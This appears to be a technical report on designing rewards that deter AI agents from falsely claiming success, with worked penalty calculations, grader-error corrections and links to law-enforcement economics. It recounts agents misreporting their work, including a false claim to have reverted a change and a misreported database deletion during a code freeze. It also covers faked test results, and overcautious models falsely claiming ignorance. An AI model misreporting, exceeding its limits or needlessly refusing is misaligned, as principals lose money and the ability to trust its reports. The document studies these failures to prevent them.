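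### Documented losses from false reports

False reports are common in records of agent failures. Al Hasan and Biswas searched the public issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools and confirmed 547 incidents. They recorded an unsupported claim, fabricated evidence or a false assurance 189 times, and financial loss in 48 incidents.

In one of these incidents, from September 2025, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without changing anything already there. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had reverted the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still in place. The agent had also added a software library without checking that it would run on the service. The library crashed production and forced an emergency rollback. The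 developer reported losing several hours.

It is hard to say how much of that loss the false report caused. The crash came from the incompatible library and would have happened even if the agent had been honest about the configuration file. Only the extra time spent tracking down a change that was supposedly gone belongs in *L*. The same problem arises in the best-known case, from July 2025, when the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze and then misreported what it had done. According to the technology news site The Stack, the customer restored the data by hand within a couple of hours. Most of the trouble would have occurred even if the agent had reported the deletion honestly. If a team counts the whole incident in *L*, the penalty for a false report will also cover the deletion, which needs its own penalty.

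*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects a wider set of 199 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026, 72 of which caused harm in real use. It assigns each incident the cause closest to the agent's decision. For only 6 of the 199, that cause was a false statement that somebody relied on. This undercounts false reports that made some other failure worse, as in the Replit case, but it suggests that clear-cut examples are rare in public records. None of the cases above gives a dollar figure for the loss caused by the false report alone.

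Public records also distort the size of losses. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of their 547 incidents high or critical in severity, and they warn that people tend to report visible, severe failures. Their collection can't show how often a given task goes wrong. Individual figures also need checking. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed source available, they had to correct 76 of them, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Public incidents are useful for listing possible kinds of damage, but the amounts should come from the principal's own costs.

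### Rare, very large losses

The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected include a $441,000 transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet that involved a token amount in the wrong unit. This shows how much a single action can cost when an agent controls money, although the incident wasn't a false report. Losses on this scale make an average from a few incidents misleading.

Suppose that 99% of the false claims that the coding team relies on cost $7,000 on average and the remaining 1% cost $500,000. The true value of *L* is then about $12,000, as in the worked case. A team that has relied on 12 false claims has an 89% chance of having seen no large loss, in which case it would estimate *L* at $7,000 and ρ at 2.0. If it has seen one large loss, it would estimate *L* at $48,000 and ρ at 13. Almost no team would get the correct ρ of 3.4 by averaging its own records.

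Estimating ordinary and large losses separately works better. The team's records are good enough for the ordinary losses. For the large ones, the team can work out what the worst plausible outcome would cost, such as the loss of a day's orders, and then look for its probability in a larger body of cases. Tang and colleagues found damage to a system in 1,372 episodes, and in 11 of them (0.8%) the damage was hard to reverse. This rate is a crude guide because the episodes include every kind of failure, but only those that developers noticed. It is still better than the team's own count of zero large losses in 12 cases, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 22%.

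Some teams will prefer to cap *L*, counting any loss above a limit as equal to the limit. A cap of $50,000 would lower the estimate of *L* to about $7,400 and ρ to 2.1. The estimate would be much more stable, because one disaster could no longer multiply it. But it would also be too low, so the agent would learn to claim success at 68% confidence when the true threshold is 77%. A cap is accurate only if something limits the principal's loss, such as an insurance policy, and even then somebody else bears the rest.

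If a team caps *L*, it should handle losses above the cap by other means. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents in simulation, five current models still repeated the reported mistake in 18–33% of runs. None of the five caused harm when the simulation required a user to confirm the action. Requiring a person's approval before an agent moves more than $1,000 removes the largest losses from *L* without relying on what the agent learned in training.

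### Carrying a range for ρ

A single value of ρ would look more precise than it is, so the next table combines pessimistic and optimistic inputs for both cases. The coding range for *q* is the confidence interval from the audit. The low value of *L* leaves out the large losses, and the high value assumes they are twice as common. The refund inputs are again illustrative.

| | Low | Central | High |
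|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: *q* and *L* | 0.82, $7,000 | 0.7, $12,000 | 0.55, $17,000 |
| Coding: ρ | 1.3 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Coding: claim threshold | 56% | 77% | 88% |
| Refund: *q* and *L* | 0.4, $100 | 0.2, $150 | 0.1, $250 |
| Refund: ρ | 2.8 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| Refund: claim threshold | 74% | 85% | 91% |

Training requires a single value of ρ. A claim of success with probability *p* of being true is worth (*V* − *F*)[*p* − (1 − *p*)ρ] more to the principal, on average, than an honest failure report. If *V* and *F* are known, this is linear in ρ, so a principal that cares only about average outcomes should use the average of the values of ρ it thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. The most likely value would usually be too low, because the range extends further above it than below.

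The range also shows where a better estimate is worth the effort. In the audit of 500 tasks, success claims about small bug fixes were reliable enough to meet the threshold even at the high end of the range. For large restructuring jobs, 77% of success claims were true, and whether that is enough depends on where in the range the loss falls. If the coding figures apply to those jobs, each claim could be worth from $520 more than a failure report to $930 less, with a central estimate of $10 less. The team should therefore audit the restructuring jobs next.

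## Converting the loss into a penalty

Training requires a score for each of the three outcomes, and ρ determines how far apart those scores should be. We assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes, so every false claim of success gets the score the developer intended.

### From dollars to scores

In the loss model, finished work is worth *V* to the principal, an honest failure report is worth *F*, and a false success claim is worth −*D*. The gaps between the agent's scores for these outcomes should be proportional to the gaps between these values, so that the choice with the higher average score is also worth more to the principal on average.

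True success scores 1 by convention, and the developer chooses *h*, the score for an honest failure report. The developer can then calculate the score for a false claim in three steps.

1. Finished work is worth *V* − *F* dollars more than an honest failure report and scores 1 − *h* more. Each dollar therefore corresponds to (1 − *h*)/(*V* − *F*) points.
2. An honest failure report is worth *F* + *D* dollars more than a false claim. At the same exchange rate, that gap is (1 − *h*)(*F* + *D*)/(*V* − *F*) points, which equals (1 − *h*)ρ.
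3. A false claim must therefore score *h* − (1 − *h*)ρ.

The drop from honest failure to a false claim is ρ times the drop from success to honest failure. Since a false claim scores −*P*, the penalty is *P* = (1 − *h*)ρ − *h*. When honest failure scores 0, the penalty is ρ.

In the coding case, a false claim that all tests pass should score −3.4 if an honest failure report scores 0, and −2.96 if it scores 0.1. In the refund case, the corresponding scores are −5.5 and −4.85.

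The loss ratio that a penalty matches depends on *h*, the score for an honest failure report. A penalty of 3 matches a loss ratio of 3 if *h* is 0, but a loss ratio of 7 if *h* is 0.5. In the coding case, a false claim scores 0 when *h* is 0.77. This reward has no negative scores, but it favors the same choices as a penalty of 3.4 with *h* at 0.

### The claim threshold

Suppose an agent claims success when the probability that it is right is *p*. Its average score is *p* + (1 − *p*)[*h* − (1 − *h*)ρ]. Subtracting *h*, the score for reporting failure instead, leaves

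(1 − *h*)[*p* − (1 − *p*)ρ].

As long as *h* is below 1, this is positive when *p* is greater than ρ/(1 + ρ), whatever the value of *h*.

| Loss ratio, ρ | Claim threshold | Score of a false claim if *h* = 0 | Score of a false claim if *h* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −1 | −0.8 |
| 3.4 (coding case) | 77% | −3.4 | −2.96 |
| 5.5 (refund case) | 85% | −5.5 | −4.85 |
| 9 | 90% | −9 | −8 |
| 99 | 99% | −99 | −89 |

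At the threshold, there are ρ true claims for every false one. Increasing ρ from 9 to 99 raises the threshold by only nine percentage points, but it cuts the share of false claims the principal should tolerate there from one in ten to one in a hundred.

In the audit of 500 coding tasks, 290 of the 300 success claims about small bug fixes were true. With *h* at 0 and a penalty of 3.4, those 300 claims score 0.85 on average. The claims about large restructuring jobs, of which 100 out of 130 were true, average just under 0, so the agent gains from making them only if it learns which ones are likely to be true.

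The refund agent might get an ambiguous reply from the payment system that leaves an 80% chance that the refund went through. Telling the shopper that the refund is on its way then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 5.5 = −0.3, so the agent should say that it could not confirm the refund. At 90%, the same message scores 0.35.

### What +1, 0 and −1 assume

We can also work backwards from any three-way reward to the loss ratio it implies. This ratio, ρ, is the gap between the scores for honest failure and a false claim, divided by the gap between the scores for success and honest failure. The most familiar scheme gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Both gaps are 1, so ρ = 1.

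That is too low for the coding team. An agent that is 60% sure gains 0.2 on average by claiming success, but the claim leaves the team about $820 worse off than a failure report would.

Anthropic has used this scheme to evaluate its models. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by OpenAI's Adam Kalai, objects that the scheme treats all errors alike. An error about an elevator's capacity is worse than one about an obscure acronym. The stakes can vary even for the same question, since a wrong birthday is usually harmless but could be harmful in a hospital that uses birthdays to verify a patient's treatment.

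A developer can also change ρ without changing the penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the score for a wrong answer at −1 and makes the reward for "I don't know", *a*, adjustable. The implied loss ratio is (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*). The reward for admitting failure would have to be about 0.55 to match the coding case and about 0.69 to match the refund case.

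### Chow's rule and negative marking

The threshold is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow studied pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. In the usual statement of Chow's rule, the loss is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right label and *c* for declining. If the most likely label has probability *p*, choosing it gives an average loss of 1 − *p*, so the system should choose it when *p* is above 1 − *c* and otherwise decline.

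If *c* is 0.2, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 80%. Declining is then 0.2 worse than being right and 0.8 better than being wrong, so ρ is 4. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 0.88 from one of 0.96, because both exceed 0.8. Likewise, an agent only needs to determine whether its probability of success is above the threshold.

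The costs can also differ from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of declining depend on the input, so each input has its own threshold. A company that uses 3.4 for bug fixes and 5.5 for refunds does the same thing.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. If a refund agent is 90% confident in a group of claims but only 75% of them are true, their average reward is −0.6 instead of 0.35. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the reward depends on how often the claims are true, not on how confident the agent is. The problem can return on kinds of tasks that were missing from the agent's training.

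In exams, the same idea is called negative marking. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists several tests that deduct marks for wrong answers or have done so, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Suppose a question has five options, a right answer earns one mark, and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a mark. A blind guess then averages 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 marks, so the deduction is just large enough to make blind guessing pointless. The loss ratio is 0.25 and the threshold is 20%, so a student who can rule out even one option should guess. The deduction deters bluffing but isn't based on any actual loss, since nobody is harmed by relying on a wrong exam answer.

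### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose instructing a model to answer a test question only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and telling it that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. Solving the claim threshold for ρ gives the same penalty. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 90% gives 9.

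They accept that the thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary. They write that the ideal penalty might reflect real harms, but that those harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. This is a strong objection to estimating the loss for a public benchmark, which has no single principal. It is weaker for a retailer that runs its own refund agent and can look up how much false refund messages have cost it.

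*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026), makes the argument in two parts. First, training a model to predict text leads it to make false statements even when the text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model with only this training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Second, later training can reduce such errors, but the tests developers use to compare models mostly reward guessing. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

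Penalizing wrong answers reverses the ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer it scores −0.56, against −0.05 for GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini also had the higher accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%.

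The main experiment tested whether the scoring rule affects the case for adopting a safeguard. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed and declined to answer if they did not. The table gives each model's score without this safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
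|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard raised every model's score under the penalty but lowered accuracy for all of them, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Stating the rule without the safeguard also raised scores, most of all for Grok 4, from 0.02 to 0.22.

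However, the models did not become cautious enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below 0 without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. A penalty of 3 is close to the 3.4 in the coding case. Newer models may respond better, but a developer shouldn't assume that an agent will act on ρ just because it is written into the instructions.

Training a model to follow a stated threshold has also proved difficult. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the prompt from Kalai and colleagues with a random threshold for each question, but the model's rate of declining did not change with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) succeeded after changing how the training algorithm treats the size of rewards. As the stated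 threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that the paper's smaller model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% threshold.

### What changes when an agent does the work

The same arithmetic applies to agents because it uses only the three outcomes and the probability of being right. But an agent can change that probability by running the tests or looking up the refund, while a model that answers a factual question from memory can do little to change it.

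Suppose a check shows for certain whether the work is done, the agent can't repair what it finds, and *h* is 0. An agent that checks first scores *p* on average, because it claims success when the work is done and otherwise reports failure. If it would have claimed success without the check, the check adds (1 − *p*)ρ to its score. If it would have reported failure, the check adds *p*. The value of the check is the smaller of the two, and it is highest at the claim threshold. In the coding case, a check is worth about $850 at the threshold of 77%, but only about $110 for a bug fix that is 97% likely to be right.

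The reward should also subtract the cost of the check. Otherwise the agent gains by running any check that raises its score even slightly, however long the check takes. With *h* at 0, one point in the coding case is worth $1,100, so a check that costs the team $55 should lower the score by 0.05.

An agent can also know that it has faked a result, and then any penalty from a perfect grader is enough to deter it from claiming success. The exact value of ρ therefore matters only for claims made on partial evidence.

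Another difference is that agents can report partial success. Kalai and colleagues concede that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete categories even for factual questions. A coding agent might truthfully write that it has fixed the bug but could not run the tests. The exchange rate from dollars to points works for such reports too. A report worth *x* dollars to the principal should score

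*h* + (1 − *h*)(*x* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*).

If an untested fix with an accurate label is worth $400 to the coding team, it scores 0.45 when *h* is 0. With this option available, the agent gives up more by wrongly claiming complete success, so it should be 88% sure that it has delivered a tested fix before saying so, instead of 77%.

### Giving costly tasks more weight

Rescaling each task separately gives every success a score of 1, so correcting a typo counts as much as repairing the payment system. This can do harm because some situations look alike to the model, and an update from one task can change its behavior on another. If the agent could learn each kind of task independently, the rescaling would do no harm, since each kind would still have the right threshold.

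Suppose that nine-tenths of the training tasks are small jobs, where finished work is worth $10 more than a failure report and ρ is 1. The rest resemble the coding case, with a gain of $1,100 and a ρ of 3.4. Suppose also that the model reaches a point that looks the same to it in both kinds of job, where a success claim is 65% likely to be true. The claim's average reward is 0.30 on the small jobs and −0.54 on the large ones. The average over all the tasks is about +0.22, so training encourages the claim. But the claim gains an average of $3 on a small job and loses an average of $594 on a large one, for an overall average loss of about $57.

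The remedy is to multiply all three scores for a task by a weight proportional to *V* − *F*. This keeps the threshold the same and makes the scores proportional to dollar values. Each bug fix then has 50 times the weight of a refund, because finished work gains $1,100 for a bug fix and $22 for a refund. The mix of training tasks should also reflect how often each kind occurs in use. If a company handles 1,000 refunds for every bug fix, refunds should have 20 times as much total influence as bug fixes.

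Standard GRPO cancels these weights because it divides each attempt's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every score by 50 multiplies both the distance and the standard deviation by 50, so the result stays the same. He et al. removed the division, which lets the size of a reward affect training.

Large scores can then dominate training. In the scheme that He and colleagues started from, the penalty grows without limit as the stated threshold, *t*, approaches 100%. They multiplied all the scores for a question by (1 − *t*)<sup>*b*</sup>, which leaves the threshold unchanged. When *b* was 0, the scores kept their full size, and the share of questions the model declined fluctuated sharply during training. When *b* was 1, no penalty exceeded 1, but the model hardly distinguished one threshold from another. Raising *b* gradually from 0 to 1 gave a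 strong signal early on and made training more stable later.

Shrinking the scores this way can counteract the dollar weights. With *b* at 1, a success scores 1/(1 + ρ), so a successful payment repair with a ρ of 3.4 scores 0.23, while a successful typo correction with a ρ of 1 scores 0.5. A team can avoid large scores by including costly tasks more often instead of weighting them more heavily. A task that appears five times as often has the same average influence as one with five times the weight, without the very large individual updates. The drawback is that the team has to run more of those tasks.

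### Should a mistake cost as much as a fake?

The formula gives the same penalty to an honest mistake and a fabrication, because the principal loses the same amount. Another reason to keep the penalties equal is that a lower penalty for mistakes would also apply to fabrications that look like mistakes. Training would then favor agents whose fabrications resemble carelessness.

The full penalty of 3.4 also gives the agent more reason to check its work. When a coding agent is 90% sure of its work, checking first raises its average score by 0.34 under the full penalty, but by only 0.10 under a penalty of 1. At the lower penalty, the agent would gain by claiming success whenever it was more than 50% sure, even though each false claim would still cost the team $3,710 more than an honest failure report.

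The main argument for treating mistakes more leniently is that heavy penalties encourage the agent to hedge, by reporting failure or heavily qualifying its result when it has probably succeeded. The principal should want some of this hedging. If a coding agent is 70% sure and can't check further, the team is better off with a failure report. Hedging does harm when the agent's confidence is above the threshold for claiming success. An agent that maximized its average score would never hedge in that case, but training doesn't reliably produce such an agent.

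Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on grade-school math with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. The model was right about 70% of the time before training, so answering every problem would earn an average of zero at a deduction of 2.3. With a deduction of about 2.9, it kept answering most problems. With a deduction of about 9, it said "I don't know" to at least 80% of them, which the researchers describe as falsely claiming ignorance. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether. Under the threshold formula, that would be the best policy only if the model's chance of being right was no more than 95% on any puzzle.

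Agents can have a similar problem. *RLVP* (2026) found that training an agent on a penalty alone, with no reward for finishing the task, reduced its success rate to zero in every run. The three-way reward keeps a score of 1 for success, but that helps little if the training tasks are so hard that the agent almost never succeeds.

The evidence from math problems and puzzles may overstate the risk of over-caution for agents that can check their work, since they can check instead of declining. It also doesn't show that mistaken claims of success harm the principal any less than faked ones. A team whose agent hedges too much should first add training tasks that let the agent check its work, and give credit for accurate partial reports. If the team lowers the penalty for mistakes instead, it also lowers the confidence threshold for claiming success, and the agent will make claims that do the principal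 more harm than good.

The case for a larger penalty is better when the agent fabricates a result. A fabricated result gives the principal reason to doubt the agent's other reports, and the estimate of *L* may not fully include that loss. The developer can avoid judging intent by adding the extra penalty whenever the agent's own log contradicts its claim, which is how Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming. An agent that says all tests pass might score −3.4 if it ran them on the wrong version of the code, and −4.4 if its log shows no test run at all.

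The surcharge would also penalize some honest mistakes, such as misreading a test result, but the agent can usually avoid those by rereading its log. It doesn't raise the threshold for uncertain claims that are consistent with the log, so it should cause less hedging than a larger penalty for every false claim. With a perfect grader, the −3.4 penalty already gives an agent that knows it has failed enough reason to admit it, so the surcharge matters most when the grader misses some of the fakes.

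## Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

In the coding case, the penalty should be 3.4 if the grader is perfect and an honest failure report scores 0. Suppose instead that the grader never flags a true claim but catches only 60% of false ones. A false claim then scores 1 four times in ten and −3.4 the other six, an average of −1.64. The agent gains by claiming success whenever it is more than 62% likely to be right, although a claim benefits the team only above 77%. On average, a claim that is 65% likely to be true raises the agent's reward by 0.08 and leaves the team about $580 worse off than a failure report would.

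### Solving for two scores

The developer can restore the threshold by choosing scores that have the intended averages despite the grader's errors. Let a claim earn *S* if the grader passes it and −*P* if the grader flags it. An honest failure report still earns *h*, and we assume the grader always recognizes one.

The grader flags a share *f* of true claims, so a true claim averages (1 − *f*)*S* − *fP*. This should equal 1. It flags a share *d* of false claims, so a false claim averages (1 − *d*)*S* − *dP*, which should equal *h* − (1 − *h*)ρ, the score from a perfect grader. Rearranged, the two conditions are

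*S* − *f*(*S* + *P*) = 1

*S* − *d*(*S* + *P*) = *h* − (1 − *h*)ρ.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

*S* + *P* = (1 − *h*)(1 + ρ)/(*d* − *f*),

and the first then gives *S* = 1 + *f*(*S* + *P*).

In the coding case, with *h* at 0, a catch rate of 60% and a false-flag rate of 2%, *S* + *P* is 4.4/0.58, or about 7.6. A passed claim should score 1.15 and a flagged one −6.4. If the grader catches only 10% of false claims, the scores become 2.1 and −52.9.

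Real graders can be worse at recognizing correct work than these examples assume. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. In one study, a language model checking answers to math problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. The last row of the table shows what the coding team would need if its grader had the same error rates.

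| Grader | *d* | *f* | Passed claim, *S* | Flagged claim, −*P* | Standard deviation of a false claim's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | −3.4 | 0 |
| Catches most fakes | 60% | 2% | 1.15 | −6.4 | 3.7 |
| Catches few fakes | 10% | 2% | 2.1 | −52.9 | 16.5 |
| Model checking math answers | 66% | 16% | 2.4 | −6.3 | 4.1 |

If *h* is 0, a developer can make a passed claim earn exactly 1 by dividing both scores by *S*. The flagged scores in the second and third rows become −5.6 and −25.2, and the claim threshold stays at 77%. But a true success then averages only 0.87 or 0.48, so the task influences training less than the developer intended.

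### Why true successes need a bonus

A developer might instead raise *P* and leave *S* at 1. Each false flag then costs the agent more, and nothing makes up for it. A true claim averages 1 − *f* − *fP*, which is less than *h* once *P* exceeds

(1 − *f* − *h*)/*f*.

With a false-flag rate of 2.5% and *h* at 0, the limit on the penalty is 39. Above that, an agent that knows it has finished the work scores better on average by reporting failure. At a false-flag rate of 2%, the limit is 49, so using the table's penalty of 52.9 without raising *S* would give true successes an average score of −0.08.

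The limit can be much lower. One of the rule-based math checkers in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones, which puts the limit at 8.6. For the model in the table, the limit is 5.2, which is below the 5.5 that the refund case requires even with a perfect grader.

Raising *S* solves the problem only if false flags are spread evenly across tasks. Suppose the grader misreads the output of one test tool, and the 2% rate comes entirely from the tasks that use it, which make up a tenth of the successes. The false-flag rate on those tasks is then 20%, and a true claim there averages −0.37 even with the corrected scores. The agent would learn to finish those tasks and report that it had failed. No single pair of scores can fix this, but teaching the grader to read the tool's output would.

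Catch rates also vary between tasks. If the grader catches 90% of false claims on half the tasks and 30% on the rest, the average is still 60%, but the corrected scores produce a threshold of 85% on the first group and 53% on the second. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a similar problem in coding tests used as rewards. One training run looked harmless on average, but close to half of the reward it gave to wrong code went to real bugs, which were concentrated on tasks that could be identified in advance by examining the tests. A developer should therefore measure *d* and *f* for each kind of task and calculate separate scores.

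### When the grader can barely tell true from false

The difference *d* − *f* is called Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied its effect on GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards. Their theory predicts that training improves accuracy when the index is positive, has no effect when it is zero, and makes the policy worse when it is negative. When they trained a small model to write Python and added artificial errors to the grader, the change from improvement to decline came at zero, as predicted.

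Their model also implies that when the index is positive, grader errors only slow learning and leave the final accuracy unchanged. But *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) found that grader errors lower the final accuracy when training includes a term that keeps the policy close to the original model, as it often does.

Even the more optimistic result doesn't carry over to a three-way reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, the same faulty grader scores both right and wrong answers, so its errors shrink the gap between their average rewards without changing which is higher. But an honest failure report earns *h* regardless of those errors. When the grader accepts false claims, their average reward rises relative to *h*, which is why the threshold fell from 77% to 62% even though the index was fairly good, at 0.6.

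As *d* approaches *f*, the required *S* + *P* grows without limit. When *d* equals *f*, the grader flags true and false claims equally often, so no choice of scores can separate them. The correction becomes impractical well before that point because the scores become so noisy. The standard deviation of a false claim's score is √(*d*(1 − *d*)) × (*S* + *P*), which is 3.7 at a catch rate of 60% and 16.5 at 10%. Estimating the average score to the same precision therefore takes about 20 times as many attempts at 10% as at 60%.

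Standard GRPO can even turn the correction into a reward for faking. In a group of ten attempts at an impossible task, five honest and five faked, a grader that catches 10% of fakes will miss all five 59% of the time. Each missed fake scores 2.1, while the honest reports score 0. A caught fake scores −52.9, a penalty large enough to outweigh the groups with no catches if the algorithm uses the full size of the scores. But standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. After that division, a group with no catches pushes the fakes up by a total of 5, while a group with one catch pushes them down by only 1.4. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the fakes gain about 2.3 per group.

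The developer should therefore remove the division, as He and colleagues did for stated confidence thresholds, or apply the correction after it. El Mansouri and colleagues applied the correction after the division. They estimated the error rates of existing reward models, which are models trained to score answers, and corrected for them, and accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points on math and 1.5 on code. That supports correcting for estimated error rates, but their rewards were binary, with no separate score for admitting failure. The method also assumes that errors occur at random among right answers and among wrong ones, but training can change which fakes the grader catches.

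### Harm divided by the chance of detection

Economists who study a similar problem in law enforcement have a standard rule that if inspectors detect only some violations, the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. A violation that does $1,000 of harm and has a one-in-four chance of detection should carry a $4,000 fine, so that the expected fine equals the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit a 1968 article by Gary Becker with reviving the subject.

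In the coding case, with a catch rate of 60% and no false flags, the rule gives a penalty of 3.4/0.6, or 5.7, but the correct penalty is 6.3. At a catch rate of 10%, the rule gives 34 and the correct penalty is 43. Using 34 instead of 43 would lower the claim threshold from 77% to 71%.

The rule falls short because of the reward that a missed fake earns. A factory that saves $2,000 by dumping its waste keeps that saving whether or not inspectors catch it. The saving is also a real benefit, which Polinsky and Shavell weigh against the harm (though they note that some writers refuse to count an offender's gains). The 1 that an agent earns for a missed fake is no benefit to anyone. The penalty has to take it back, on average, as well as covering the principal's loss. With *h* and *f* at 0,

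*P* = ρ/*d* + (1 − *d*)/*d*.

The first term is the legal rule, and the second is the smallest penalty that removes any expected gain from an outright fake. At a catch rate of 10%, that penalty is 9, as calculated for deterrence at the start.

The legal theory also covers false flags. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) allows for courts that acquit some guilty people and convict some innocent ones. Both errors weaken deterrence, the second because people who obey the law may be fined anyway. If the authorities examine everyone, the fine should be the harm divided by the difference between the conviction rates for the guilty and the innocent. These rates correspond to *d* and *f*. An agent loses *S* + *P* when the grader flags its claim, and the correction for grader errors also divides by *d* − *f*.

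A higher fine also falls on more innocent people and discourages them from useful activities that might lead to a wrongful conviction. Polinsky and Shavell cite the economist Ivan Png's remedy, which is to subsidize people for taking part in the activity. Setting *S* above 1 serves the same purpose for an agent that has done the work.

Becker also concluded that, because deterrence depends on the expected fine, the state can save money by raising fines as far as possible and catching fewer offenders. The equivalent in training would be a cheap grader with an enormous penalty. Polinsky and Shavell find that mistaken convictions alone do not defeat Becker's argument, but that it weakens when people dislike risk. Risk aversion doesn't apply to a training algorithm, but the algorithm needs more attempts when scores are noisy, so a developer who saves money on the grader may spend the savings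 on extra training runs.

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, objects that dividing by the probability of detection is "almost never necessary". If people can avoid all risk of punishment by meeting a clear standard, any sufficiently large penalty will deter them. This argument applies to an agent that knows it has failed, but not to one that claims success on partial evidence.

Craswell's main objection applies when the probability of detection falls as behavior improves. In his example, a firm can take a precaution that is worth $10,000 to society and lowers the firm's chance of having to pay for a leak from 25% to 10%. If damages equal the actual harm, the precaution already saves the firm exactly $10,000 in expected damages. If damages are multiplied by four, it saves the firm $40,000, so the firm would take precautions that cost far more than they are worth.

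Agents can create the same problem. Suppose crude false claims, made without running any tests, lose the principal 4 points each, and the grader catches 90% of them. Near misses, where the agent ran most of the tests, lose the principal 2 points each, and the grader catches 30%. If the two are equally common, a single penalty based on the averages is 5.7 points. The agent then scores an average of −5 for crude claims and −1 for near misses. That gap is 4 points, but the principal's losses differ by only 2, so the agent has too much incentive to run most of the tests instead of none.

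Separate penalties of 4.6 for crude claims and 9 for near misses would correct this. The near misses get the larger penalty, although they are the milder falsehood, because the grader catches them less often. The same thing happens in Craswell's example when each firm gets its own multiplier. He points out that few legal systems calculate penalties case by case, but a developer can do so more easily if the grader records what was wrong with each claim it flagged.

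### Audits, insurance and reputation

Three papers from 2026 apply economic theory to agents that might misreport. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) consider a principal that can't check every report, such as a benefits office that relies on what applicants say about their savings. The principal announces how often it will audit each kind of report. The agents then choose, from the responses that serve their own interests, the one that is worst for the principal. The larger the payment a report brings, the more often the principal must audit it to deter lying.

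A developer could use this to run fewer expensive checks. If a success claim earns 1 and an audited fake earns −3.4, auditing a random 23% of claims brings the average reward for a known fake down to zero. Making that average match the team's loss at the same audit rate would take a penalty of about 18.

In Das and colleagues' model, a higher penalty never makes the principal worse off. But they assume that an audit reveals every misreport and never flags a truthful agent. With a false-flag rate of 2.5% and *S* fixed at 1, raising the penalty past 39 makes finished work earn less on average than a failure report, so their result doesn't apply to a grader that makes mistakes.

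*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) examines how a company could exploit an insurance policy that covers its agent. The insurer charges for each risky action. If the agent produces a badly formatted command, the action never happens, so under a naive contract the insurer records a safe outcome and charges nothing. In one set of runs, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid commands about 36% of the time. A company could profit from such an unreliable model if the charges it avoided exceeded the value of the lost work and the cost of the failures. Chen proposes sending each failed command to a person and charging a fee at least as large as the average charge avoided.

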